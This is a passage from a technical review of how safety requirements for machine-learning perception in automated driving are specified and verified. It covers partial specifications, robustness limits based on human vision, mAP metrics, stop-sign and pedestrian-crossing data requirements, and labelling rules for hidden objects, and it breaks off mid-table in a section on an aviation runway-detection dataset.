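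The car then can no longer identify what is in front of it. Salay and Czarnecki mention the case in which a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to identify which is a person. In more everyday driving, the loss makes prediction harder. A pedestrian may change direction at any moment, while a rolling bin follows simple physics, so a planner that receives only the label "obstacle" has to give every bin as much room as a pedestrian.

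Developers can avoid this loss by keeping both detectors in what is called a safety envelope. The programmed obstacle detector alone provides the safety-critical function, and the trained pedestrian detector improves the driving within the limits set by the obstacle detector. This arrangement does not help when the vehicle has to respond to what an object means. A lidar cannot tell a stop sign from an advertisement of the same size and shape, so reading signs still requires a trained model.

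### Forms of partial specification

For the functions that remain, Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input x that satisfies the precondition, x and the output F(x) together must satisfy the postcondition. A precondition might limit this requirement to images with enough light.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows how to learn from data a readable description of the conditions in which a detector works reliably, which is close to a precondition. This description is useful, but it only records where the detector happens to succeed. If developers adopt it as the precondition, the specification no longer covers the difficult conditions. Those conditions are still hazardous, so the car needs another safeguard for them.

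The other forms are easiest to explain with a function that outputs "yes" or "no" for whether an image contains a pedestrian.

| Form | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition C | If x satisfies C, then F(x) = yes | An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian |
| Necessary condition C | If F(x) = yes, then x satisfies C | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall |
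| Invariant g | F(g(x)) = F(x) | Shifting the image content one pixel to the right does not change the answer |
| Equivariant pair g, g′ | F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) | For a detector that draws boxes, the same shift moves the box one pixel to the right |
| Probabilistic constraint | A large set of inputs and outputs fits a known distribution | The heights of detected pedestrians are distributed like those of real ones |
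| Contextual constraint | The output fits the surroundings | A pedestrian is within a stated distance of the road and not in a shop window |

Salay and Czarnecki qualify the first two examples with the phrase "with high likelihood", and both have exceptions. The sufficient condition does not cover a person who is in a wheelchair, has one arm, or has their head hidden behind a post. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, exceeds the height limit, but not the 9-foot limit that Salay and colleagues suggested a year earlier.

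For a filter that deletes "pedestrians" taller than 8 feet (2.44 m), measurement error is a more practical problem than people who really are that tall. A single camera infers height from distance, so if it overestimates the distance by 25%, a person 1.96 m tall appears to be 2.45 m tall, and the filter deletes a real pedestrian.

A correctly measured necessary condition removes false alarms, but it cannot reveal a miss. In automated emergency braking, misses are the worse error. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, explains that a miss can lead to a collision with an unprotected person, whereas unnecessary braking risks a rear-end collision in which the car body protects the occupants. A second sensor can also check a reported pedestrian, but an unreported one goes unnoticed. The easily checked height limit therefore guards against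 the less serious error.

Salay and Czarnecki do use it to guard against missed pedestrians. When the trained detector has low confidence, a simple fallback rule treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This helps only if the car has already detected the object.

A network that outputs "no" for every image satisfies every necessary condition and every invariant. It would violate the sufficient conditions, but those cover only some pedestrians. Partial specifications therefore cannot replace the recall requirement.

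### One constraint in five uses

Salay and Czarnecki identify five points in a component's life cycle at which a partial specification helps. The constraint that adding snow does not change an object's class illustrates how useful such a specification is at each point.

- In the dataset, developers can add artificial snow to labelled dry-weather images and keep the labels. They can do this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.
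- When choosing the model type, developers should prefer one with the constraint built in. Convolutional networks suit the shift constraint because they treat a shape in much the same way wherever it appears, and researchers have built networks that do the same for rotations. These designs rely on symmetries, which can be undone. Snow hides detail for good, so the snow constraint gains nothing here.
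- In training, developers can add a penalty to the loss function whenever the outputs for an image and its snowy copy differ. This makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.
- In verification, testers can run the finished model on pairs of images and count the changed answers. They need no labels, because they compare the model with itself.
- In operation, software can check outputs against the constraint and trigger a safe response to a violation.

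This approach depends on how well the artificial snow resembles real snow. If developers use the same generator for training and verification, a flaw in it, such as flakes that never settle on clothing, will affect both and go unnoticed. Real snow also changes what people wear and where they walk.

### Human vision as the limit

The snow constraint is impossible to meet if taken literally, so a usable invariant needs a limit on how much the image can change. If adding a little snow never changes the network's answer, then repeatedly adding a little more never changes it either. Eventually a street with a pedestrian and the same street without one become the same white image, so the network would have to give the same answer for both streets.

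Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take that limit from people: a change to an image that does not affect a human's decision should not affect the model's either. They measure the change with an existing score of perceived image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for a perfect copy and approaches 0 as detail disappears. The visual change is

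Δ = 1 − VIF

and Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

To choose realistic changes, they compared 50 image transformations with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They judged 45 to be relevant to safety. Of those, 31 could vary continuously, and they tested eight.

About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The experiment on the main image collection yielded 80,000 answers, half of them for unaltered images. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues then estimated the Δ at which human performance dropped significantly, and used it in two requirements:

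- Correctness-preservation: for changes up to a limit t_c, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- Prediction-preservation: for changes up to a limit t_p, the model must keep its own answers at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

| Transformation | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
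| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When contrast was reduced or increased, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.77, but their individual answers became less consistent from 0.28. The limits apply only to images like those in the experiment. For a collection of much smaller images, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues give the two brightness limits as 0.8 and 0.86 in one place and as 0.87 for both in another, so an engineer would have to recompute them from the data.

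None of the 13 image classifiers tested, all from 2022 or earlier, met the requirements at 95% confidence. Some failed mainly because of the test. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.53% of the original images correctly and 99.08% of the noisy ones. To pass, its accuracy on noisy images had to exceed its accuracy on the originals by 1.645 standard deviations. The published standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so it needed an accuracy of about 100.5%. Other classifiers failed because their accuracy dropped substantially. On the small pictures, one network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

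The requirements are also relative to each model's own score on the original images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier that gets a third of the originals and a third of the altered images right satisfies correctness-preservation. An engineer would still need to derive a separate minimum accuracy from the hazard.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to 14 kinds of image corruption and finds a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown. It also finds that some corruptions affect people in similar ways, which could reduce the number of human experiments needed.

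These limits can be traced to a hazard only if human vision is good enough for the task, and a 200-millisecond glance at a still picture of a car is weak evidence about driving. European railway law offers a firmer basis for the comparison. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that Regulation 402/2013 allows a new system to be judged against a "reference system" with an acceptable safety record, which can be a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn when a cube appeared on or near the track in a simulator. The data include reaction times and distances but not the number of cubes drivers missed, so they cannot yet be used to set a target for recall.

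Human performance can also be a low standard. Tagiew and Balaji cite German field experiments in which drivers detected a person at 240 m by day but at less than 60 m at night. A camera system that only matched those drivers would have the same weakness in the dark.

Engineers can instead base the limit on the machine's performance. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) finds the image quality at which detectors begin to lose substantial performance, and proposes using it to set requirements for the sensor. This helps engineers choose a camera for a given detector, but it cannot show that the detector is good enough, because the limit is derived from the detector's own performance.

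### The grounding problem

Unlike the limit on snow, the sufficient condition about arms and legs describes a pedestrian, but it uses terms that are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki write the condition in formal logic: x is an object that contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. The formula is exact, but no program can check it against pixels until someone defines "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

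Salay and Czarnecki suggest a notation closer to images, the deformable part model, which represents a body as parts with flexible connections. Software can fit the model to a picture. Developers still train it partly from examples, but a person can examine it and understand which shapes it allows. They would accept any notation as a specification if it covers a large set of cases, has a formal meaning, lets people understand its limits and supports automated reasoning.

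*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) attaches small trained models to the internal layers of two object detectors to locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. It then checks the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the small models find an arm where the detector reports nobody, the detector has probably missed someone, so this rule addresses the dangerous error.

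The grounding was weak, with the located body parts overlapping the true ones at scores between 0.14 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. The rule still gave some information about misses. Given one image with a sizeable missed area and one without, it ranked the faulty image as more suspicious about 63% of the time for one detector and 70% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. With a strict alarm threshold, at least 95% of its alarms for the weaker detector were correct, but it could then find as few as a tenth of the faulty images.

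In the worst cases inspected, one detector seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets, which a rule about limbs can hardly prevent. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that assumptions about anatomy can produce unfair safety guarantees. A rule that expects two arms and two legs protects people with amputations less well.

### Borrowing meanings from vision-language models

Vision-language models learn how well a text fits a picture from large collections of captioned images, so they can be used to connect words to images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model, CLIP, to give meaning to the terms of a formal specification language. One rule requires that whenever a classifier answers "truck", "wheels" fits the image better than "ears". The paper generates 522 such comparisons for a ten-class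 classifier.

To check the rules, they learned a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's. The classifier's final layer was also linear, so a solver needed only seconds to prove a rule or find a counterexample. They limited the proofs to regions around known images because most possible inputs are meaningless noise.

A proof of this kind is valid only relative to CLIP's version of "wheels" and to the learned map. The map sometimes fails. For example, CLIP recognised one picture as a plane but classified it as a ship when it received it through the map. The truck rule is only a necessary condition, so a classifier that never answers "truck" satisfies it.

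Later work also uses language models to help write the requirements. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes that a language model offer several formal readings of an English sentence, and that an engineer reject the wrong ones by looking at scenarios in which they differ. A vision-language model then evaluates the terms of the remaining reading on images. In the paper's example, a rover must reach a traffic cone, and the software treats the cone as reached when the similarity that CLIP computes between the image and a caption exceeds 0.4. The paper presents this as a research idea and gives no error rates. The formal requirement is precise, but the meaning of "reaching the cone" now depends on CLIP and on the choice of 0.4.

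Robotics researchers have taken up the same idea. *From Language to Logic*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, uses a vision-language model to label regions of a robot's map so that rules written in words can apply to them. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) uses such a model to classify statements like "the drawer is empty" as true, false or unknown. The "unknown" value would be useful in a safety specification because the system could respond cautiously instead of assuming that a condition holds.

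The grounding problem remains, because a second trained model now determines what counts as a "leg". That model also lacks a complete specification, and engineers need evidence about its errors. The check is most valuable when the two models fail on different images. If both were trained on pictures that rarely show wheelchairs, they may well miss the same people.

### Whether "identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement

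Salay and colleagues argued in a 2017 paper that "identify pedestrians" is completely expressible, but they also wrote there that perception functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". These claims are compatible if the first is about the hazard and the second is about the right output for each image.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between requirements, specifications and domain assumptions. A requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world, a specification S describes what the machine must do, and domain assumptions D describe the machine's surroundings. Engineers must show that D and S together ensure R.

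They applied it to a simulated car with a trained pedestrian detector and a programmed brake. The requirement was that the detector always detect pedestrians, assuming they are visible. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brake, and the car hit the child in every run of the scenarios concerned. The requirement did not mention children, but it was complete in the sense that a child is a pedestrian, so each miss violated it.

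The team could therefore keep the requirement and repair the system. Further training on 1,000 annotated examples of children reduced the collision rate in the failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Separately, changing the brake to engage gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% reduced the rate to 8% (2 of 25 runs). These are small samples from a simulator, but they show that an abstract requirement can reveal a failure its writers did not foresee.

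The requirement to "detect pedestrians" does not specify how much fog the system must handle. Bennaceur and colleagues counted misses in 50% fog as violations and treated extreme fog as outside the intended conditions. They had to add limits on visibility, thresholds for confidence and response time, and a statement of how strongly the car brakes when detection is uncertain.

Considering the hazard answers some of the remaining questions about meaning. A person in a wheelchair counts because the car could injure them, and a mannequin does not. The hazard is less helpful when only a shoe is visible beneath a parked van. If a child is wearing the shoe, the car should avoid them, but the shoe might be lying there alone, and the labeller still has to choose an answer.

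## Writing data requirements that trace to the safety requirement

Data requirements tell labellers what to do when, for example, they see a single shoe under a parked van, and tell the people collecting images how many partly hidden pedestrians to include. An assessor should be able to trace each data requirement up through the model requirement to the hazard.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which describes the method for building safety cases mentioned earlier, sorts these requirements under four headings. The examples in the table come from that document.

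| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the samples match the intended operating domain | The camera sits where it will sit on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views |
| Completeness | Which variations in the domain the samples include | Images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps |
| Accuracy | How well the labels match the truth | A pedestrian's position is the part of the body closest to the roadway |
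| Balance | How the samples are distributed over classes and features | A stated proportion of men and women in medical data |

Completeness here means coverage of the ODD, not a complete specification. Balance applies to features as well as classes. The AMLAS guidance cites a model for detecting acute kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men, an imbalance that equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected.

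### The stop-sign example

In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example for a traffic-sign detector: Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, goes from the vehicle down to the data. The derivation starts from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. It also considers how many signs the vehicle will meet, how many frames show each sign, and how much distance the vehicle needs to stop comfortably. Hawkins gives no values for these quantities, so a reader cannot recompute the three safety requirements that result:

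- SR1: the network detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames taken within 80 m of it.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the detected position is within 1.2 m of the true one.

SR2 is ambiguous. It could limit false detections to 1% of frames, or it could forbid only false detections made with more than 99% confidence. The first reading is more natural. At 30 frames per second, it would allow 18 false detections a minute, so later software would have to filter them out.

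Hawkins turns all three into one model requirement, MLR1: a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 adds that the model must reach this score over these ranges:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
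| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

### How mean average precision works

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and testers compare this box with the labelled one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the detector's is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

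The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If engineers accept only the most confident boxes, precision is usually high and recall is low. As they accept less confident ones, recall rises and precision tends to fall. Plotting precision P against recall R gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR, for R from 0 to 1

*EPSM* (2025), a paper on safety metrics for perception, explains that average precision (AP) applies to one type of object and that mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all types.

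MLR1 does not state an IoU threshold, so two testers could obtain different scores from the same model. It should also refer to AP rather than mAP, since a stop sign is a single class. The example's dataset has 43 classes, and if a tester averaged over all of them, an AP of 0.06 for stop signs and 0.92 for each of the other 42 classes would give an mAP of 0.90.

### Whether one score preserves three requirements

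Even with AP for stop signs alone, a score of 0.90 does not guarantee any of the three safety requirements.

A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, has an AP of 0.90, so it meets MLR1. But it fails SR1, because its recall cannot exceed 0.90 at any confidence threshold.

Precision accounts for false detections, but it also depends on how often signs appear in the test data. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames without one. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 0.99. If only one frame in 1,000 on the road shows a stop sign, the same detector has a precision of about 0.09. SR2 limits false alarms per frame without a sign, and engineers can't calculate that rate from an AP score without knowing the make-up of the dataset.

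The link to SR3 is even weaker. Suppose the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box. A box centred on the sign but only 71% of the correct width and height has an IoU of 0.5 and counts as correct. With that box, the vehicle would place a sign that is 80 m away at 113 m, an error of 33 m. To keep the error within 1.2 m, the IoU would have to be about 0.97. Stereo cameras or maps could give a more accurate distance, but then the position requirement would depend on them and not on the IoU.

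Hawkins recognises that engineers must justify the threshold, and asks them to show that an IoU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement. This would establish only that the test never rejects a box whose position is acceptable. For safety, engineers must show the converse, that every box with an unacceptable position fails the test.

A failed IoU test can also be harmless. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a safety case for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. In one test image, the detector's box had an IoU of only 0.3 with the labelled box, probably because a single visible pixel of the pedestrian, well below the arm, had greatly enlarged the label. This counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right if the pedestrian had been in the car's path.

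The requirements set a separate limit for each safety-relevant quantity. The network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and its false detection rate may not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 m. It must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. An assessor can check each limit against the hazard it addresses.

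A composite score also contains a judgement about which kind of error is worse, and that depends on the machine. *Synthetica* (2024), a paper on training data for robots, questions mAP for this reason. It associates precision with the robot's safety and recall with completing the task. For a car approaching a stop sign, recall matters to safety at least as much as precision does.

### The five data requirements

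The BSI example used about 52,000 images from German roads, and the developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. The table lists the data requirements and what the developers did to meet them.

| Requirement | Heading | How the developers met it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | The cameras differed, but had comparable performance and identical resolution |
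| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | They searched for signs that UK roads do not have and removed them |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Accuracy | They trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| DR4: every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | Balance | They merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
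| DR5: there are samples for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Completeness | They found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

The synthetic images came from simple mathematical models for fog and from generative AI for glare and rain. The developers inspected random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) gives a rule for checking such a list: a model requirement, a data requirement or both should cover each requirement that engineers allocate to the component. The stop-sign example breaks this rule because SR1 applies within 80 m, but neither the model requirements nor the data requirements mention distance. A dataset of signs photographed from 15 m could satisfy all five data requirements without providing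 any information about signs at 80 m.

DR1 to DR5 also don't require image sequences, so a set of 52,000 unrelated photographs could satisfy them. The derivation of SR1 relies on the vehicle having several frames in which to find each sign, so clustered misses matter, as they did for lane markings and runway signs. Testers can measure clustering only on continuous recordings of a vehicle approaching a sign.

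The developers did not meet DR4 as written. The UK regulations define far more signs than the 43 classes in the German images, and merging the wildlife warnings changed the list of classes instead of supplying the missing samples. The merger may well be harmless, because drivers slow down for both deer and wild horses. But it changes the requirement, so the developers should have recorded and justified it as an amendment.

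### Testing a public dataset against written requirements

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied the same four headings to a self-driving car on UK roads in daylight. The car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derived the detector's requirements from this. It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m away, miss them in no more than one frame in five, and locate them to within 50 cm. It must do so throughout the ODD and despite defined faults in other parts of the system.

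Fourteen data requirements follow, numbered RQ4 to RQ17. Gauerhof and colleagues checked them against JAAD, a public collection of driving videos recorded in North America and Eastern Europe.

| Heading | What the requirements ask for | What JAAD contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (RQ4–RQ8) | A vehicle's view of the road, with UK types of crossing and pedestrian, from a similar camera in a similar position | No UK locations and no pelican crossings, where pedestrians operate the traffic lights; no people with disabilities; a suitable camera position |
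| Completeness (RQ9–RQ13) | A "sufficient range" of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, partial views and effects of system faults | Rain and snow but no fog; nobody running; most pedestrians very close to the car; some partly hidden; no effects of faults |
| Accuracy (RQ14–RQ16) | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large in any dimension; every pedestrian correctly labelled | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
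| Balance (RQ17) | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | Little information on the number of samples per feature |

The dataset was therefore unsuitable, as Gauerhof and colleagues had expected. The exercise was still useful because it produced a list of specific gaps, each with a possible remedy, such as filming pelican crossings. A general judgement that a public dataset is "not good enough for safety" would not have shown which data were missing.

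The lack of distant pedestrians may have affected the trained detector. Its log-average miss rate (the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms) was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Small figures are harder to detect anyway, so the data cannot account for all of the difference.

The 50 m distance also shows how an error at a higher level of specification can affect the data requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second when braking comfortably, and conclude that it needs around 50 m to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering only 25 m. It would cover 50 m in three seconds only if it didn't slow down. The mistake is on the safe side, and the extra 25 m happens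 to leave 1.5 seconds for detection and reaction. However, RQ11 requires images from distances up to the one at which the car must decide, so anyone who corrects the braking distance also has to revisit the data requirement, which a recorded link between the two makes possible.

### Wording that cannot be checked

All five completeness requirements for crossings specify a "sufficient" range without giving a number, so an assessor can show that the data fail a requirement only when they contain no examples of the required kind. In the study, the lack of fog was easy to establish because the ODD included fog and the videos had none. Some images did show partly hidden pedestrians, and the assessment there was only that more could be added.

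The requirement that the camera match the vehicle's has a similar weakness. Gauerhof and colleagues explain that lenses differ in distortion, darkening towards the edges and colour fringes, but they accept the JAAD cameras because the resolution is compatible. The BSI example likewise accepts its images because camera performance is "comparable" and the resolution is equal. It does not include where the cameras were mounted, although a footnote to DR1 lists mounting position as part of being representative.

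Borg, Henriksson and colleagues reused the crossing requirements for their simulated car but deliberately replaced "sufficient" with numerical ranges. Their data must include pedestrians moving at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h, at distances from 10 to 100 m. This precision makes even a small shortfall visible. The fastest pedestrian in their data runs at 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), slightly below the required 15 km/h.

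The developers could be this precise partly because the simulator offered only eight human figures, and their ODD allowed one pedestrian at a time in clear daylight. Even so, their requirement for images of all types of pedestrian in the ODD has a gap. The full collection meets it, but the developers divided the eight figures among three datasets, leaving three adults for training and the only child in the verification data. That makes verification a demanding test, but the network never learned from an image of a child. A data requirement should therefore specify which dataset it applies to.

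The next table rewrites some of the stop-sign requirements. The numbers are placeholders that engineers would have to derive.

| As published | Problem | A version that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Images "sufficiently representative" of the vehicle's camera | It names no property and no limit | Same resolution and lens type, mounted within 10 cm of the vehicle's camera position; recall on matched images from the two cameras differs by at most one percentage point |
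| All signs are UK signs | An empty dataset would pass | Also, at least 1,000 training images of each UK sign that the vehicle must obey |
| Samples for each viable combination of conditions | "High" fog has no scale, and one image per combination is enough | Fog stated as visibility in metres; at least 50 images per combination, from ten or more places |
| Nothing on distance or sequences | SR1 applies within 80 m and relies on repeated chances to detect the sign | Verification data include continuous approaches to stop signs, from 80 m down to 10 m |

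Stating fog as visibility in metres also exposes a conflict with the safety requirement. If visibility is below 80 m, a sign 80 m away does not appear in the image, and the network cannot learn to detect it however much data it is trained on. The engineers would have to exclude such fog from the ODD or make the vehicle drive more slowly so that the required detection distance is shorter.

### Labelling rules for hidden objects

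When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, a labeller can draw a box around the visible part or around the whole estimated body. Either convention can work, but the choice affects safety.

Suppose a person 1.8 m tall stands 20 m from a vehicle with the lower half of the body hidden. The vehicle has a single camera 1.4 m above a flat road and estimates distance by treating the bottom edge of the box as the person's feet. If the network has learned to box only visible parts, the bottom edge is at the waist, 0.9 m above the ground, and the vehicle would place the person 56 m away.

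Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a template for recording such choices and the reasons for them. Filled in for this case, it reads roughly as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | A pedestrian is partly hidden, for example the lower half |
| Context | Urban environment |
| Action | Draw the box around the full estimated extent of the pedestrian |
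| Constraint | The box includes the estimated position of the feet on the ground |
| Rationale | Path prediction needs the whole body and the point of contact with the ground |

Other fields hold a visual example, an acceptance criterion (such as an IoU of 0.95 with a reference label) and a link to the system goal that the rule serves. Some of the published examples give only "verified during data review" as the criterion, which has the same fault as "sufficient".

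Mixing conventions also distorts test results. If 60% of a pedestrian is hidden, a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.4 with the box around the whole person. If a network were trained on one convention and tested on the other with a threshold of 0.5, the test would count that pedestrian as missed even though the network had found them.

In the case of the shoe under the van, a labeller can use a rule about full extent to decide where to draw the box, but not to decide whether anyone is there. Peng and colleagues require labellers to flag ambiguous frames, which the engineers and the labelling company review in a weekly call. People who know the hazard then make the decision, which can become a rule for later cases.

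How labellers settle disagreements also matters. The AMLAS guidance cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images. When they chose labels by discussing the cases instead of by majority vote, the same model's relative error fell by 30%.

### More data where the risk is higher

DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign. With 52,000 images and 43 classes, each class would have about 1,200 images, the same for stop signs as for parking signs. Equal numbers prevent the network from neglecting rare classes, but they do not reflect the harm that an error could cause. All three safety requirements in the example concern stop signs, which is a good reason to collect more images of them, especially in the conditions where detection is hardest.

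Peng and colleagues set minimum shares for road users that detectors often miss. In their emergency-braking example, at least 10% of road users must be in wheelchairs, 15% on e-scooters and 5% children. At least 5% must be more than half hidden. These shares are deliberately far higher than on a real street, but they don't explain why they chose 10% for wheelchairs.

Separate quotas also don't guarantee enough examples of combinations. If being hidden is unrelated to using a wheelchair, only 0.5% of the road users will be wheelchair users who are more than half hidden. The detector may be most likely to miss these people, so they need their own quota.

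### Why test data need a different distribution

Balanced training data help a network learn, but verification data have to reveal its failures. Under the AMLAS guidance, the verification team should look for realistic ways to break the model. Difficult conditions seldom occur together, so a dataset that reflects normal driving will contain few combinations of them. In the BSI example, the verification team added images at the extremes of each range, as well as combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

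If verification data contains a larger share of difficult frames than the road does, a score on it does not estimate performance on the road. Suppose recall is 0.97 in ordinary frames and 0.70 in difficult ones. If half of the verification frames are difficult, overall recall is 0.835. If one frame in 100 is difficult on the road, overall recall there is about 0.967. The safety requirement for stop signs is a recall of 0.95, so the model would fail on the verification data and pass on the road, even though its recall in difficult frames is 0.70 in both cases.

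The data requirements should therefore include two kinds of test data. One matches the distribution specified for operation and is used to estimate error rates. The other concentrates on difficult and dangerous cases, with a separate result for each condition. MLR1 sets a single threshold of 0.90 but does not specify which distribution it applies to.

### What engineers report

Interviews suggest that few companies write data requirements this precisely. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies in the Swedish automotive industry, then discussed the results in a workshop with 25 people, including five of the interviewees. They found no common measure for the variety in a dataset. One interviewee wondered how to show that the data covered "not only enough children, but also enough variety of children".

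Annotation quality had no agreed definition either. When workshop participants voted on the most important issues in annotation, consistency received 16% of the 31 votes and pixel precision received none. One interviewee explained that hundreds of annotators had interpreted a specification differently, so the same type of object was given different classes in different images. By this account, defining the classes matters more than the rule that boxes be at most 10% too large.

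The same interviews, reported in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, show where tracing from hazards to data tends to fail. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 discussed the practice or difficulty of breaking requirements down. One interviewee could work out roughly what accuracy a vehicle function needs, but not how precise the annotations must be, because that depends on how the software works. Another described customers who send carefully written annotation requirements with data that make those requirements impossible to meet.

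*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems from 19 interviews with 20 people at six companies and four research organisations, held between September 2024 and February 2025. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the interviews. Annotators disagreed about how to interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts", and some guidelines didn't specify whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One participant could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem.

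Two of these three studies use the same 19 interviewees, and the third has some of the same researchers, so their findings are not independent. They establish that experienced engineers struggle with data requirements, but not how often a poor requirement leads to an unsafe detector.

Heyn and colleagues conclude that engineers can only create a data specification iteratively, because they have to analyse the available data to find out what else they need. A safety process in which the specification comes first can still accommodate this if the team records every version and checks the data again after each change. Peng and colleagues require each batch of annotations to carry the version number of the rules that applied to it. If images of heavy rain are scarce, adding a quota for them strengthens the link to the safety requirement, but dropping heavy rain from the list weakens it unless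 the vehicle also stops driving itself in heavy rain.

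## Checking the gathered data against their requirements

Dataset verification is the one step at which engineers can check a finished product against its specification in the conventional way. For example, they can count the images of heavy rain and compare the total with a written quota. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO/PAS 8800. Verification confirms with objective evidence that the data meet the stated requirements, while validation confirms that they suit their intended use.

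Their examples resemble ordinary software tests. One requirement is at least 10,000 training and validation images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 fully annotated images passes and a set of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated also fails, which shows that 1,500 images missed the annotation step. Another requirement allows at most 70% of an annotated pedestrian to be hidden, so 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails.

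However, eleven thousand copies of one annotated photograph would pass the first test. The second test requires more precision than annotators can deliver, because they have to estimate the size of the hidden part of an object.

### From a landing cone to image properties

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller example from aviation. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset for a system that uses a camera to help land an aircraft. A trained detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners, and conventional geometry calculates the aircraft's position from them. LARD is for training and testing the detector. Its training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, and its test set also includes real frames from landing videos.

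The ODD begins as a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
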